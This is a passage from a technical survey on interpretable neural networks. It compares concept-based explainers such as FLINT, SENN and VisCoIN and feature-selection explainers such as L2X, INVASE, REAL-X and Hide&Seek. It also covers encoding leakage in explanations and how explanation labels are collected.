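E is entropy, computed after a softmax turns the strengths into proportions. It is low when one attribute dominates and high when all are equally strong. Φ̄ is the average list over a batch of images. The final part adds up the strengths and keeps them from growing without limit, which the entropy terms do not prevent.

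Suppose there are two attributes, and one image has strengths (4, 0) and another has (0, 4). Each image has an entropy of 0.09, which is concise. Their average is (2, 2), with an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two attributes. L_cd rewards both the low entropy of each image and the high entropy of the average. But if every cat gives (4, 0) and every truck gives (0, 4), the attributes are just the class labels under other names, and the explanation only repeats the prediction.

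FLINT's developers wanted the diversity term to help prevent this, but they still ran into it when they used the last block of an 18-layer predictor or set β too high. They dealt with it by using earlier layers and adjusting the weights of the losses. (They also introduce the terms in stages, because training with all of them from the start works badly.)

### Accuracy and fidelity

The main experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and sketches (QuickDraw), each with ten classes. The developers compared FLINT's fidelity with that of LIME and VIBI, a trained explainer that selects informative patches of the image. All figures are percentages.

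| Dataset | Accuracy: predictor alone | Accuracy: predictor trained with explainer | Accuracy: explainer | Fidelity: LIME | Fidelity: VIBI | Fidelity: FLINT | Fidelity: FLINT on a frozen predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 67.3 | 88.4 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 31.5 | 65.5 | 93.2 | 89.1 |
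| QuickDraw | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 76.3 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

Joint training barely changed the predictor's accuracy. This was also true for 200 bird species, where accuracy fell from 71.3% to 71.0%. Fidelity was lower there, at 80.0%, but the explainer's top five answers included the predictor's answer for 96.7% of the photographs.

FLINT's developers call the comparison with LIME and VIBI unfair, because those methods treat the predictor as a black box while FLINT uses the predictor's hidden layers. Also for fairness, they left a prototype-based classifier out of the CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw comparisons, because it would have needed substantial changes to run on those datasets.

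A more useful baseline is the agreement expected from accuracy alone. On CIFAR-10, two classifiers with accuracies of 84.5% and 84.0% and independent errors would agree on about 71% of images. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult images, so the true baseline is higher, but a fidelity of 93.2% still suggests that the explainer follows the predictor's answers. On MNIST the same calculation gives 97%, so a fidelity of 98.7% is only weak evidence of this.

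The last column of the table gives results for a frozen predictor, to test whether joint training made the predictor easier to explain. Fidelity with the frozen predictor was about the same on MNIST and QuickDraw and slightly higher on FashionMNIST. Joint training clearly improved fidelity only on CIFAR-10, by four points. Even that gain is hard to interpret, because the developers halved β for the frozen version to stop the attributes from turning into class labels, and a lower β puts less pressure on fidelity.

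Raising fidelity can also make the attributes less informative. In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, an explainer attached to the ninth convolutional layer of the sketch classifier reached 78.0% fidelity, and one attached to the sixteenth reached 96.0%. But attributes most easily collapse into class labels in the layers nearest the output. Fidelity also depends on the number of attributes. On the sketches, it was 19.5% with four attributes and 57.6% with eight.

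Disagreement between the networks may be useful. On 141 of 20,000 test sketches, the predictor was right but its answer was not among the explainer's top three. The three sketches of apples that only the predictor classified correctly did not look like apples. The developers suggest that such conflicts could indicate when not to trust a prediction. Kronenberger and Haselhoff did something similar when they rejected traffic signs whose reported attributes did not fit the class.

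### Concepts that make the prediction

FLINT's predictor does not use the attributes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, had earlier proposed a system, SENN, in which the answer is computed from the concepts:

f(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x) · h_i(x)

One network computes the concept strengths, h_i(x), and another computes a coefficient for each concept, θ_i(x). In a standard linear model the coefficients are fixed, but here they depend on the image. Without restrictions on them, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore add a stability penalty to the classification loss:

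L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x) · ∇h(x)‖

∇f(x) measures how the output changes as each pixel changes, and ∇h(x) measures how the concepts change. If the coefficients were constant, the two sides would be equal and the penalty would be zero. The penalty therefore favors coefficients that stay nearly constant for similar images. A decoder loss and a sparsity penalty shape the concepts, as in FLINT.

SENN's accuracy on handwritten digits was 99.11% without the stability penalty and 98.7% at the penalty's strongest setting. On CIFAR-10, it was 78.56%. The FLINT paper reports 77.8% for SENN on CIFAR-10 and 84.7% for a plain classifier, but the two used different underlying networks, so the gap can't be attributed to the use of concepts alone.

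Although SENN's answer passes through the concepts, they may contribute little to it. The FLINT paper reports how much accuracy fell when the concept strengths were shuffled within each image. SENN lost 0.5 percentage points on the digits, 0.3 on the sketches, 10.9 on clothing and 17.5 on CIFAR-10. The coefficient network receives the whole image, so it can probably identify the class with little help from the concepts.

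FLINT's explainer dropped by 74 to 88 points under the same shuffling, so its class prediction depends on the attributes. But the shuffling would not change the predictor's answer, so we can't conclude anything about the predictor from this result. FLINT's developers point out that anyone who prioritizes faithfulness could discard the predictor's last layers and use the explainer as the classifier. On the figures above, that would lower accuracy by half a point on CIFAR-10 and nearly four points on FashionMNIST.

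### The same module with and without concept labels

*A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2022) attaches a similar parallel explainer to a standard classifier. One layer turns the classifier's features into concept strengths, and another predicts the class from the concepts. The basic loss has three parts: classification error, the error of a decoder that rebuilds the image, and the mismatch between the classifier's prediction and the one made from the concepts. If concept labels exist, a fourth part penalises the difference between the learned concepts and the labels.

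This lets researchers measure what labels add to the same architecture. AwA2 contains photographs of 50 kinds of animals labelled with 85 attributes, and CUB-200 contains photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes.

| Dataset | Concept labels | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy from concepts alone | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | no | 81.04% | 79.29% | 97.84% |
| AwA2 | yes | 85.70% | 83.30% | 97.19% |
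| CUB-200 | no | 63.05% | 61.49% | 97.52% |
| CUB-200 | yes | 65.28% | 62.59% | 95.87% |

Concept labels raised the classifier's accuracy by 4.7 points on animals and 2.2 on birds, so the explanation loss seems to have improved the shared layers here. Fidelity fell slightly. Sarkar and colleagues don't list the same classifier's accuracy without the module alongside these results, so the table doesn't show whether the module itself helps or hurts accuracy.

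They also compare it with a concept bottleneck model, an in-series design that first predicts the labelled concepts and then computes the class from them. It reached 81.61% on animals and 64.17% on birds. With labels, Sarkar and colleagues' classifier beat it on both datasets. On birds, however, the concepts alone gave only 62.59%, so the classifier owed its lead there to information outside the concepts. (Sarkar and colleagues call accuracy from concepts alone "faithfulness". It measures how much the concepts reveal about the true class, not whether the classifier used them.)

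Labels reduced the average distance between the learned concepts and the human ones only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.89 on animals and from 1.29 to 1.14 on birds. The distances without labels are hard to interpret because nothing in the loss links an unlabelled concept to a particular human attribute.

Sarkar and colleagues also tried a substitute for concept labels that needs no human labelling. They rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained an extra layer to predict the angle from the concepts. This raised accuracy from the concepts alone by half a point or less on CIFAR-10 and the animal and bird datasets, whereas concept labels raised it by four points on the animal dataset. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the gain was 0.6 or 1.6 points, depending on which of the paper's two baselines is used.

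On ImageNet, the unlabelled concepts spanned related classes. One responded to tigers, cheetahs and other cats, and another to wolves and dogs. On CIFAR-10, where the system had ten concepts for ten classes, each concept corresponded to features of a single class, which is close to the collapse that FLINT's developers tried to avoid.

### Object parts in a frozen network

A loss term can also specify what kind of thing a concept should be. Zhang, Yang and Wu (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks (extended abstract)*, wanted every concept to be a part of an object, such as a head or a leg, and had no part labels. Their explainer is post hoc. It takes features from a middle layer of a frozen image network and sends them down two tracks. The "interpretable" track contains filters that should each respond to one object part, and the "ordinary" track takes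 textures and everything else. The explainer combines the tracks as

x_enc = p · x_interp + (1 − p) · x_ordin

and a decoder then tries to reproduce the frozen network's own later features. The loss contains the reconstruction error, a term −η · log p that rewards a large share for the interpretable track, and a loss for each filter. The filter loss is low when the pattern of a filter's activity reveals a great deal about where a part is in the image, so it favours filters that respond to one part and nothing else.

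Zhang and colleagues used bird photographs to measure how much the location of each filter's response varied relative to the object. For VGG-16, a standard image network, this instability fell from 0.137 in the original filters to 0.049 in the explainer's. They interpreted its p of 0.96 to mean that object parts could represent about 96% of the network's feature information. For AlexNet, an older network, p was only 0.58. The loss directly rewards a high p, so it is safer to treat p as a setting learned under that incentive than as a measurement of the network.

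### Naming the attributes

All these loss terms replace labels with assumptions about form, such as that concepts should predict the class, preserve the image, be few at a time or stay in one place. None of them refers to a human word. Swapping attributes 3 and 7 in FLINT, along with all their weights, would leave every loss term unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't push attribute 3 to mean "red head", and a second training run may produce a different set of attributes.

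Naming attributes after training still takes much less labour than labelling them in every image. Labelling 312 attributes in each of the 6,033 bird photographs that Sarkar and colleagues describe takes about 1.9 million judgements. FLINT used 180 attributes for birds, so a person would have at most 180 to name. But names added after training cannot influence what the network learns, and some attributes may not be meaningful enough to name.

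The decoder loss seems to matter most for whether people can name a learned concept. Without it, FLINT's explanations stayed concise, but for most of the attributes, the images that activated them no longer shared a visible pattern. Sarkar and colleagues saw the same on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose slightly without the decoder. In both cases, the researchers judged whether the images shared a pattern by looking at examples.

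To identify an attribute, FLINT takes the three training images from a class that activate it most strongly. It starts from a faint copy of each image and changes the pixels to make the attribute stronger, which exaggerates whatever the attribute responds to. This revealed attributes for long sleeves, shared by pullovers, coats and shirts, and for wheels, shared by cars and trucks.

They tested their names on 20 people, most of them aged 24 to 31 and with at least a master's degree in a technical field. Respondents saw images and a description for each of ten attributes from the sketch classifier, and said whether the two matched. Four descriptions were deliberately wrong and referred to another part of the same object. Respondents accepted the correct descriptions in 77.5% of cases and rejected the wrong ones in 83.7%. This shows that people can recognise a suitable name, but not that they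 would have come up with it themselves. The developers also chose which ten of the 24 attributes to include.

These pictures become hard to read for larger photographs. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) replaces FLINT's decoder with a generative model already trained to produce realistic images. The system, VisCoIN, freezes this generator and the original classifier and trains three other parts: a concept layer on the classifier's hidden layers, a linear layer that predicts the class from the concepts, and a "concept translator" that converts the concepts into the generator's input. The reconstruction loss compares the generated image with the original on pixels, perceptual similarity and the classifier's output.

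A user can see what a concept means by multiplying its strength by up to four and watching how the generated image changes. For the bronzed cowbird, strengthening one concept enlarges the bird's red eye, so the user can name the concept without guessing what several photographs have in common.

VisCoIN's concept-based prediction was right for 79.4% of bird photographs, compared with 80.6% for the frozen classifier, 77.2% for FLINT's explainer and 51.8% for the module from Sarkar and colleagues. Parekh and colleagues also removed the most relevant concepts, regenerated the image and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They adapted this test from *Listen to Interpret* (2022), which extended the work to sound. Its method explains trained audio networks using non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits a recording into components that add up to the whole.

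On birds, with the lowest threshold for relevance, removing relevant concepts lowered the class probability by a median of 0.251 for VisCoIN and 0.004 for FLINT. Removing VisCoIN concepts at random lowered it by 0.034. The test depends on the decoder as well as the concepts, so FLINT's result doesn't by itself show that its concepts are irrelevant. If a blurred reconstruction has already lost the species, the probability is already low and removing a concept can't lower it much further. On portraits, where the only classes were young and old, the median fall was 0.254 for FLINT and 0.267 for VisCoIN.

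Even with better pictures, a concept can have more than one meaning. When Parekh and colleagues strengthened one portrait concept, the generated face both squinted more and had more beard.

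## Explainers that mark parts of the input

An explainer can also point to part of the input. It returns a mask that selects certain pixels or words, and the reader looks at what the mask leaves visible. Nobody has to name an attribute or compare a sentence with the photograph. Some of these explainers learn from highlights that people have drawn, but the ones described here need only class labels. Their training signal comes from hiding or altering everything outside the mask and checking whether a network still gives the right answer, which a computer can do for any example.

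### A mask beside the answer

Suppose a network's answer stays "woodpecker" as long as the pixels of the red head keep their values, whatever happens to the other pixels. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) calls such a set of pixels a sufficient reason. The whole photograph always qualifies, so smaller sets are more informative. But finding the smallest one for a trained network is NP-complete even in the easiest version of the problem, where the other pixels all take fixed values, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Post hoc methods therefore rely on shortcuts. They also have to run the frozen network on partly overwritten images unlike any in its training data, and its answers may mean little there.

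Bassan and colleagues train the network to produce the mask itself, a method they call sufficient-subset training (SST). The network has two outputs on top of the same hidden layers. One gives the class probabilities, and the other gives a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Pixels with a number of at least 0.5 form the mask. During training, the network processes every image twice. On the second pass, the pixels in the mask keep their values and the rest take replacement values. The loss is

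L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

L_pred is the usual classification error. L_faith takes the class the network predicted for the full image as its target and measures how far the class probabilities for the altered image are from it. L_card sums the values in the mask output, which keeps the mask small. This is a parallel explainer, because the network's prediction for the full image doesn't use the mask.

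Bassan and colleagues fixed λ at 1 and searched for a good value of ξ. When ξ was close to zero, the mask stayed at about half the pixels. They think the random starting weights had selected an arbitrary half, and that this half was already enough to preserve the answer.

The replacement values can be a fixed colour such as black ("baseline" masking) or random ("probabilistic" masking). In "robust" masking, an adversarial search looks for the changes that most damage the prediction, with a limit on how much each pixel can change. The main image experiments compared SST with three post hoc methods and set this limit at 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, "marked" is the average share of pixels in the mask, and "kept" is the share of test images for which the prediction stayed the same under the adversarial changes.

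| Method | Digits: marked | Digits: kept | CIFAR-10: marked | CIFAR-10: kept | ImageNet: marked | ImageNet: kept | ImageNet: seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 20.88% | 86.47% | 20.29% | 88.94% | 118.6 |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 0.87% | 84.64% | 0.15% | 77.32% | 262.4 |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 60.70% | 92.41% | 78.97% | 90.92% | 266.5 |
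| SST | 1.42% | 99.28% | 12.99% | 90.43% | 0.46% | 80.88% | about 0.0001 |

SST produces an explanation far faster than the other methods, but only on the digits does it also have both the smallest masks and the most stable answers. Classification accuracy rose by 0.15 points on the digits but fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. The comparison also involves different networks, since the post hoc methods explain an ordinary classifier, while the SST network was trained on the kind of altered image used in the test.

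An SST mask for a digit contains about eleven of the 784 pixels, but the other pixels change by at most 0.12, so the digit remains clearly visible. When Bassan and colleagues blacked out everything outside these masks, the prediction stayed the same for only 11.82% of digits, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Networks trained with black replacement values needed 23.69% of the pixels to preserve 96.52% of predictions. The eleven pixels therefore show what makes the prediction resistant to small changes, but they are not enough to identify the digit. The masks are easy to misread because the published pictures show them on a black background, which suggests that these pixels alone are enough.

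A word can't be altered only slightly, so hiding words is a stricter test. On the sentence-pair task that Camburu used, SST marked 39% of the words and preserved 95.88% of answers when a neutral placeholder replaced the rest. SIS, the best of the post hoc methods there, marked 12.74% and preserved only 49.29%. When random words were the replacements, SST had to mark 53.69%. Accuracy fell by less than one point in all the language experiments. A mask that marks half a sentence explains little, but these masks do retain the words the network needs.

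The second pass roughly doubles the computation in a training step, and robust masking adds ten steps of adversarial search. Training took 3,159 seconds instead of 477 on CIFAR-10, and about 80 hours instead of 21 on ImageNet. If the hardware was comparable, the extra 59 hours equal the time Anchors needs for about 1,800 explanations, at two minutes each. Training time also depends on the settings. With black replacement values, the digit network finished in 27 seconds instead of 311, because it used a higher learning rate and stopped after two passes through the data.

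### Selectors

In the in-series version, a selector receives the whole input and chooses which features to keep, and the predictor computes the answer from those alone. This seems to guarantee faithfulness, because the predictor can't use features it never receives.

Most selectors train on some version of the same loss:

L = −log p(y | x_s) + λ · |s|

Here s is the set of features that the selector keeps, x_s is the input with the other features hidden, and |s| is the number of features kept. The first term is the predictor's error on the correct label, y. Both networks are trained to lower the average loss over the training data. If y is another network's output instead of the true label, the same pair of networks can serve as a post hoc explainer.

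Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the design for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). Their selector keeps some words of a review, and the predictor estimates the rating from those words. They use squared error for the first term and add a third term that counts the changes between kept and skipped words. Keeping words 3, 4 and 5 involves two changes, and keeping words 3, 7 and 12 involves six, so the selector tends to keep phrases rather than scattered words.

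L2X, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, keeps at most k features of every input. The builder sets k, and there is no penalty for the number of features kept. L2X aims to maximise the mutual information between the kept features and the answer, that is, how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the answer. INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, gives each feature its own probability of being kept and penalises the number kept, so that number can differ from one input to the next. It also trains a third network on the full input, which makes training steadier without changing which solution is best. Keeping or dropping a feature is a discrete choice that blocks the gradient, and the two methods get around this in different ways.

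REAL-X uses the same selector loss as INVASE but trains the predictor differently. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Have We Learned to Explain?* after finding that selectors and predictors trained together can achieve a low loss without explaining anything.

### The answer hidden in the choice

Suppose a selector for images of handwritten digits must keep as few of the 784 pixels as possible. The hidden pixels are set to a value that no real pixel has, so the predictor can distinguish them from the ones the selector kept. The selector could classify the full image and then keep a single pixel whose position encodes the digit. It would keep the first pixel in the top row for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on up to the tenth for a 9. These pixels are black in practically every image, so their values contain almost no information about the digit. But the predictor can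 learn to identify the digit from which pixel is visible, with the fourth meaning 3.

This arrangement has a much lower loss. Suppose a selector that doesn't encode the digit needs 40 pixels of its outline and leaves an average prediction error of 0.05. With λ = 0.01, its loss is 0.05 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.45. The selector that encodes the digit has no prediction error and keeps one pixel, so its loss is 0.01. Changing λ doesn't help, because the encoding selector has a lower prediction error and also keeps fewer pixels.

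Jethani and colleagues prove that this is a general property of the loss. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. The proof works by counting the signals a selection can encode. Ten classes require ten different signals, and choosing one pixel out of 784 provides 784. When the label is uncertain, the selector can also encode probabilities, since there are 307,721 ways to keep two pixels or fewer. The predictor then needs only a table that maps each pattern of kept pixels to class probabilities.

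L2X found such a solution in practice. With k = 1, it classified 96.0% of digits correctly from a single pixel, while an ordinary classifier trained on the same data got 97.8% from all the pixels.

The mask is still technically faithful to the predictor, which used only that pixel and its position. But the selector did the classifying, and nothing explains the selector. The in-series design guarantees only that the mask is faithful to the predictor, and joint training can shift almost all of the classification to the selector.

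Sufficient-subset training has a similar weakness when the replacement value is fixed. Its loss also trains the answering layers on masked images, so they could learn to associate mask shapes with classes. The share of answers that masking leaves unchanged would not reveal this, because it is measured with the same network that was trained on the masks.

### Features whose absence is informative

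A selector can also leave out a decisive feature while reporting the others correctly. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. Temperature, which the paper calls a switch feature, matters every day because it determines which sales count. Suppose the selector shows the temperature on cold days and hides it on warm ones. The predictor learns that a missing temperature means a warm day, so omitting temperature from the explanations for warm days loses no accuracy and lowers the loss by λ on each of those days.

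Ellinson and colleagues prove that solutions of this kind always exist when a feature matters only through the range it falls in. The selector can hide the feature at least as often as its most common range occurs. If 70% of days are warm, temperature can be missing from 70% of explanations without reducing accuracy. Jethani and colleagues earlier proved a stronger result for a narrower case. If each branch uses its own set of features, the best solution never shows the feature that determines the branch, because the set of kept features already identifies it. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal value makes a heart scan the informative test, and a normal one may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector that shows only the X-ray leaves out the troponin value that made the X-ray the more useful test.

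Both groups tested this on artificial data with eleven random numbers per example. The sign of the eleventh determines which of two formulas produces the label, and there are three datasets with different pairs of formulas. The table gives the range over the three for the share of important features found, and how often each method identified the switch. (The 2026 switch figures are medians over repeated runs.)

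| Method | Important features found, 2021 test | Important features found, 2026 test | Switch found, 2021 test | Switch found, 2026 test | Typical run time, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 79–81% | 44–53% | 24–62% | about 58% | 3 seconds |
| INVASE | 80–86% | 83–90% | 38–47% | about 51% | 79 minutes |
| REAL-X | 94–98% | 88–98% | 100% | 100% | 76 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | not tested | 97–99% | not tested | 100% | 5 seconds |

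INVASE is the clearest case of leakage. The switch is negative in half the examples, so Ellinson and colleagues expected that a selector could leave it out half the time, and INVASE left it out at almost exactly that rate. When they corrected only this error in its output, the share of important features it found rose to at least 99.8% on all three datasets.

The 2026 figures for L2X are weaker evidence. L2X picked five of eleven features, so random picks would find 45% of the important ones. It found 83 to 91% when trained on a million examples instead of 10,000, so its poor result with the smaller set probably has more to do with training than with leakage.

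### Two repairs and what they cost

Encoding requires a predictor that learns the selector's code. REAL-X prevents this by training the predictor only on random masks, in which each feature has a 50% chance of staying visible. A random mask contains no information about the digit, so the predictor has to learn to predict from the visible values. The selector trains against this predictor with the usual loss, either in the same loop or after the predictor is trained, with similar results.

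This changes the losses in the digit example. A black pixel in the top row is equally likely under every digit, so the REAL-X predictor gives each digit a probability of about 0.1. The prediction error is then 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, and the encoding solution has a loss of 2.31. The honest solution still has a loss of 0.45 if the predictor predicts equally well from its 40 pixels.

A predictor trained on random masks may do less well when it sees only a few features. Random masks on a digit keep 392 pixels on average and hardly ever fewer than 340, so the predictor almost never sees an input with only 40 during training. It also has to handle every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Ellinson and colleagues suspect that very sparse inputs explain why REAL-X predicted less accurately in their tests. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant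 features than INVASE in the 2021 test. They made up 3 to 11% of its selections, compared with 1 to 3% for INVASE.

Jethani and colleagues use the same idea to test selectors. They train a separate network, EVAL-X, on random masks and then use it to predict the label from the features a selector has kept. If the selector's own predictor does well and EVAL-X does badly, the kept values probably don't contain the information needed to predict the label. Jethani and colleagues also tested BASE-X, a version of REAL-X with ordinary joint training, on the digits.

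| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X is the most useful comparison because it differs from REAL-X mainly in how the predictor is trained. That difference raises REAL-X's score by 30 points. However, EVAL-X is trained the same way as the REAL-X predictor, so the two probably make some of the same mistakes, which favours REAL-X. As a check, Jethani and colleagues trained 2,048 models on the artificial data, one for each subset of its eleven features. These models scored slightly higher than EVAL-X and still ranked REAL-X first, but this check would be infeasible with 784 pixels.

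On chest X-rays, the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones, and guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Given the regions L2X selected, L2X's own predictor was right in 75.0% of cases and EVAL-X in 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29. This is good evidence that REAL-X's selections are plausible, since they followed the edges of the heart, which a doctor would measure.

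Hide&Seek keeps joint training and changes what fills the gaps. Its selector gives each feature a number, m, between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

z = m · x + (1 − m) · x̂

where x̂ is the value of the same feature in a randomly chosen training example. A hidden temperature becomes some other day's temperature, so the predictor can't simply read the gap as "warm". In the digit example, the code disappears altogether, because the top-row pixels are black whether the selector keeps them or not. Since m varies smoothly, a gradient can pass through the whole system. This makes training fast, together with a small network and a penalty on m that grows during training.

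Blending also has the drawback that a feature counted as unimportant can still carry information about its original value. Ellinson and colleagues count a feature as important when m is above 0.5, but at m = 0.4 the blended value still has a correlation of 0.55 with the original for independent draws. This may matter little in practice, since the learned masks mostly matched the true rules in their artificial data.

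The random values can also form impossible combinations, such as 30°C on a day with record sales of hot chocolate, which a predictor could learn to recognise. Drawing the replacements from days that match the visible features would avoid this but is difficult. Ellinson and colleagues tried one approximation, and it performed slightly worse. With ordinary random draws, Hide&Seek still found the switch in more than 99% of cases at every level of correlation they tested, up to 0.9.

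They claim that leakage would be impossible with matched replacements and all-or-nothing masks. They treat the set of visible features as fixed, but the selector chooses it after seeing the input. Suppose half the days are warm and the selector shows the temperature only on those days. On cold days the predictor gets a random temperature, which is cold half the time. A cold reading therefore means the day was cold, and 75% of readings are warm instead of 50%. The choice still leaks some information, but the predictor can no longer identify every cold day. Hiding the temperature now reduces accuracy, which is probably why the method works.

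The results on less artificial data are mixed. Ellinson and colleagues took real records of credit card customers, generated labels with the same formulas and used age as the switch. They measured F1, which is high only when a method finds most of the important features and marks few others. On the three datasets with a switch, Hide&Seek scored 71 to 81, INVASE 57 to 74 and REAL-X 52 to 66. On one dataset without a switch, INVASE scored 100 and Hide&Seek 67. When 89 irrelevant features were added to the artificial data, INVASE beat Hide&Seek 84 to 70 on one of the three switch datasets, and REAL-X beat Hide&Seek 68 to 66 on another. Hide&Seek and INVASE were equally good at predicting which customers really defaulted.

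### A definition of encoding and a test for it

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the failure precisely. (Ranganath also worked on REAL-X.) Let v be a set of features, a their values, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the explainer selects exactly that set. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that really occur, the label still depends on E_v when the values are known. In those cases, usually,

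p(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v = a)

In the digit example, seeing only that the fourth pixel is black gives a probability of about 0.1 that the digit is a 3. Knowing that the selector chose this pixel raises the probability to 1, so the explanation is encoding. An explainer that marks the same pixels in every image can't encode anything, because its choice never varies. The definition also covers switch features. In the café example, knowing that the selector hid the temperature adds information that the visible sales figures don't contain.

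It also lets Puli and colleagues classify tests of explanations. A weak detector gives its best possible score only to explanations that don't encode. A strong detector ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They use an example with three fair coins, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, to show where existing tests fail. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. The explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c, which determines whether the label depends on a or b.

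Two established tests, ROAR and FRESH, check how well a new model predicts the label from the features that the explanation left out. Here those features are c and the irrelevant coin, which together reveal nothing about the label. Both tests therefore give the explanation a perfect score, so neither is even a weak detector.

EVAL-X does better, as Puli and colleagues prove that it is a weak detector, but it fails the stronger requirement. When c is hidden, coin a predicts the label with probability 0.7, so the encoding explanation has an average error of 0.44 under EVAL-X. An explanation that always shows only c doesn't encode, but its error is 0.69, the same as guessing, so EVAL-X ranks it below the one that encodes.

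This affects REAL-X too, because its selector minimises the same error plus a penalty λ for each feature. Showing c together with the relevant coin lowers the error to 0.33 but adds the penalty for a second feature. For any λ between about 0.12 and 0.25, the explanation that hides the switch has the lowest REAL-X loss. Jethani and colleagues used λ from 0.05 to 0.1 on their artificial data and found the switch every time. The repair therefore works when the penalty is low enough for the selector to show the features it needs, but it can fail when the builder insists on very short explanations.

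Puli and colleagues measure encoding directly by calculating how much information the indicator gives about the label once the values are known, averaged over the explanations that occur. This quantity is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode. It is about 0.10 nats (a unit of information) for the explanation that hides c and zero for the one that always shows c. They base a new test, STRIPE-X, on this quantity and prove that the test is a strong detector.

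They then used STRIPE-X to find encoding in explanations that a large language model produced for the sentiment of film reviews. They illustrate how this could happen with an invented review that calls the writer's day terrible and the film "not great". An explainer can use "not great" to classify the review as negative, and then mark "terrible" because that word is stronger evidence of a negative review. The marked word predicts the right label even though it describes the day and not the film.

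## Where the supervision comes from and how much is needed

A selector can learn to mark pixels from class labels alone, whereas Camburu and colleagues had to collect some 570,000 written explanations to train their sentence generators. Other methods take less effort. Annotators can pick a reason from a list, experts can write a few rules that cover many examples, and a system can start with a hundred explanations and generate the rest itself. These methods usually maintain accuracy on the task. Their effect on the quality of the explanations is less certain, partly because researchers often test the explanations against labels produced by the same low-effort methods.

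### Written reasons and reasons from a list

e-SNLI, the dataset that Camburu and colleagues built, has human explanations for 549,367 training pairs, 9,842 validation pairs and 9,824 test pairs. Even at this size the labels have problems. Their wording often gives away the class, and the crowd workers who judged them for Narang and colleagues rejected 22%.

How long an explanation takes to give depends on what the annotator has to do. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* cites studies in which experts often took no longer to give a label and an explanation than to give a label alone. Those studies collected "rationales", a term that usually means passages marked in a text. Someone who has just read a review to label it already knows which passage decided the label, so marking that passage is quick, while writing a sentence of explanation is more work.

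In *TED* (Teaching Explanations for Decisions), Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018) have annotators choose reasons from a fixed list instead of writing them. Each training example consists of an input, a label and an explanation code. In the simplest version, the label and the code together form a new class. Suppose doctors recommend treatment A for two different reasons, treatment B for two others and treatment C for only one. The classifier then learns five classes, A1, A2, B3, B4 and C5, instead of three. If it predicts B4, the system returns treatment B and reason 4. This works with any unmodified classification algorithm and needs no separate explainer. The system can only return reasons from the list, so a regulator could read the complete list of grounds on which it might refuse a loan.

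Hind and colleagues tested this on tic-tac-toe and loan data. For tic-tac-toe, they labelled 4,520 unfinished positions, each with a move and one of four reasons for it: it wins, it blocks the opponent, it creates a threat, or the square is simply empty. A small network chose the right move in 96.5% of test positions when trained on moves alone, and in 97.4% when trained on moves and reasons. With the latter training, it got both the move and the reason right in 96.3% of positions. On the loan data, training with reasons raised accuracy from 99.2% to 99.6%, and the reason was right in 99.4% of cases.

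The loan figures are less impressive than they look because the classifier was learning to reproduce two short rules. The original data contain about 10,000 applications and whether each borrower later fell at least 90 days behind, but no reasons. Hind and colleagues therefore used two rules that predict repayment with 72% accuracy. In the roughly 28% of cases where the rules disagreed with what the borrower had done, Hind and colleagues changed the label to fit the rules. They then used the same rules to assign each application one of eight reasons. They acknowledge that the accuracies may be artificially high.

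They also say that TED's explanations are meant to replicate how a human expert reasons, not to probe how the model does. A loan reason counts as correct if it matches the one the rules give, whatever the classifier computed, so these results do not measure faithfulness.

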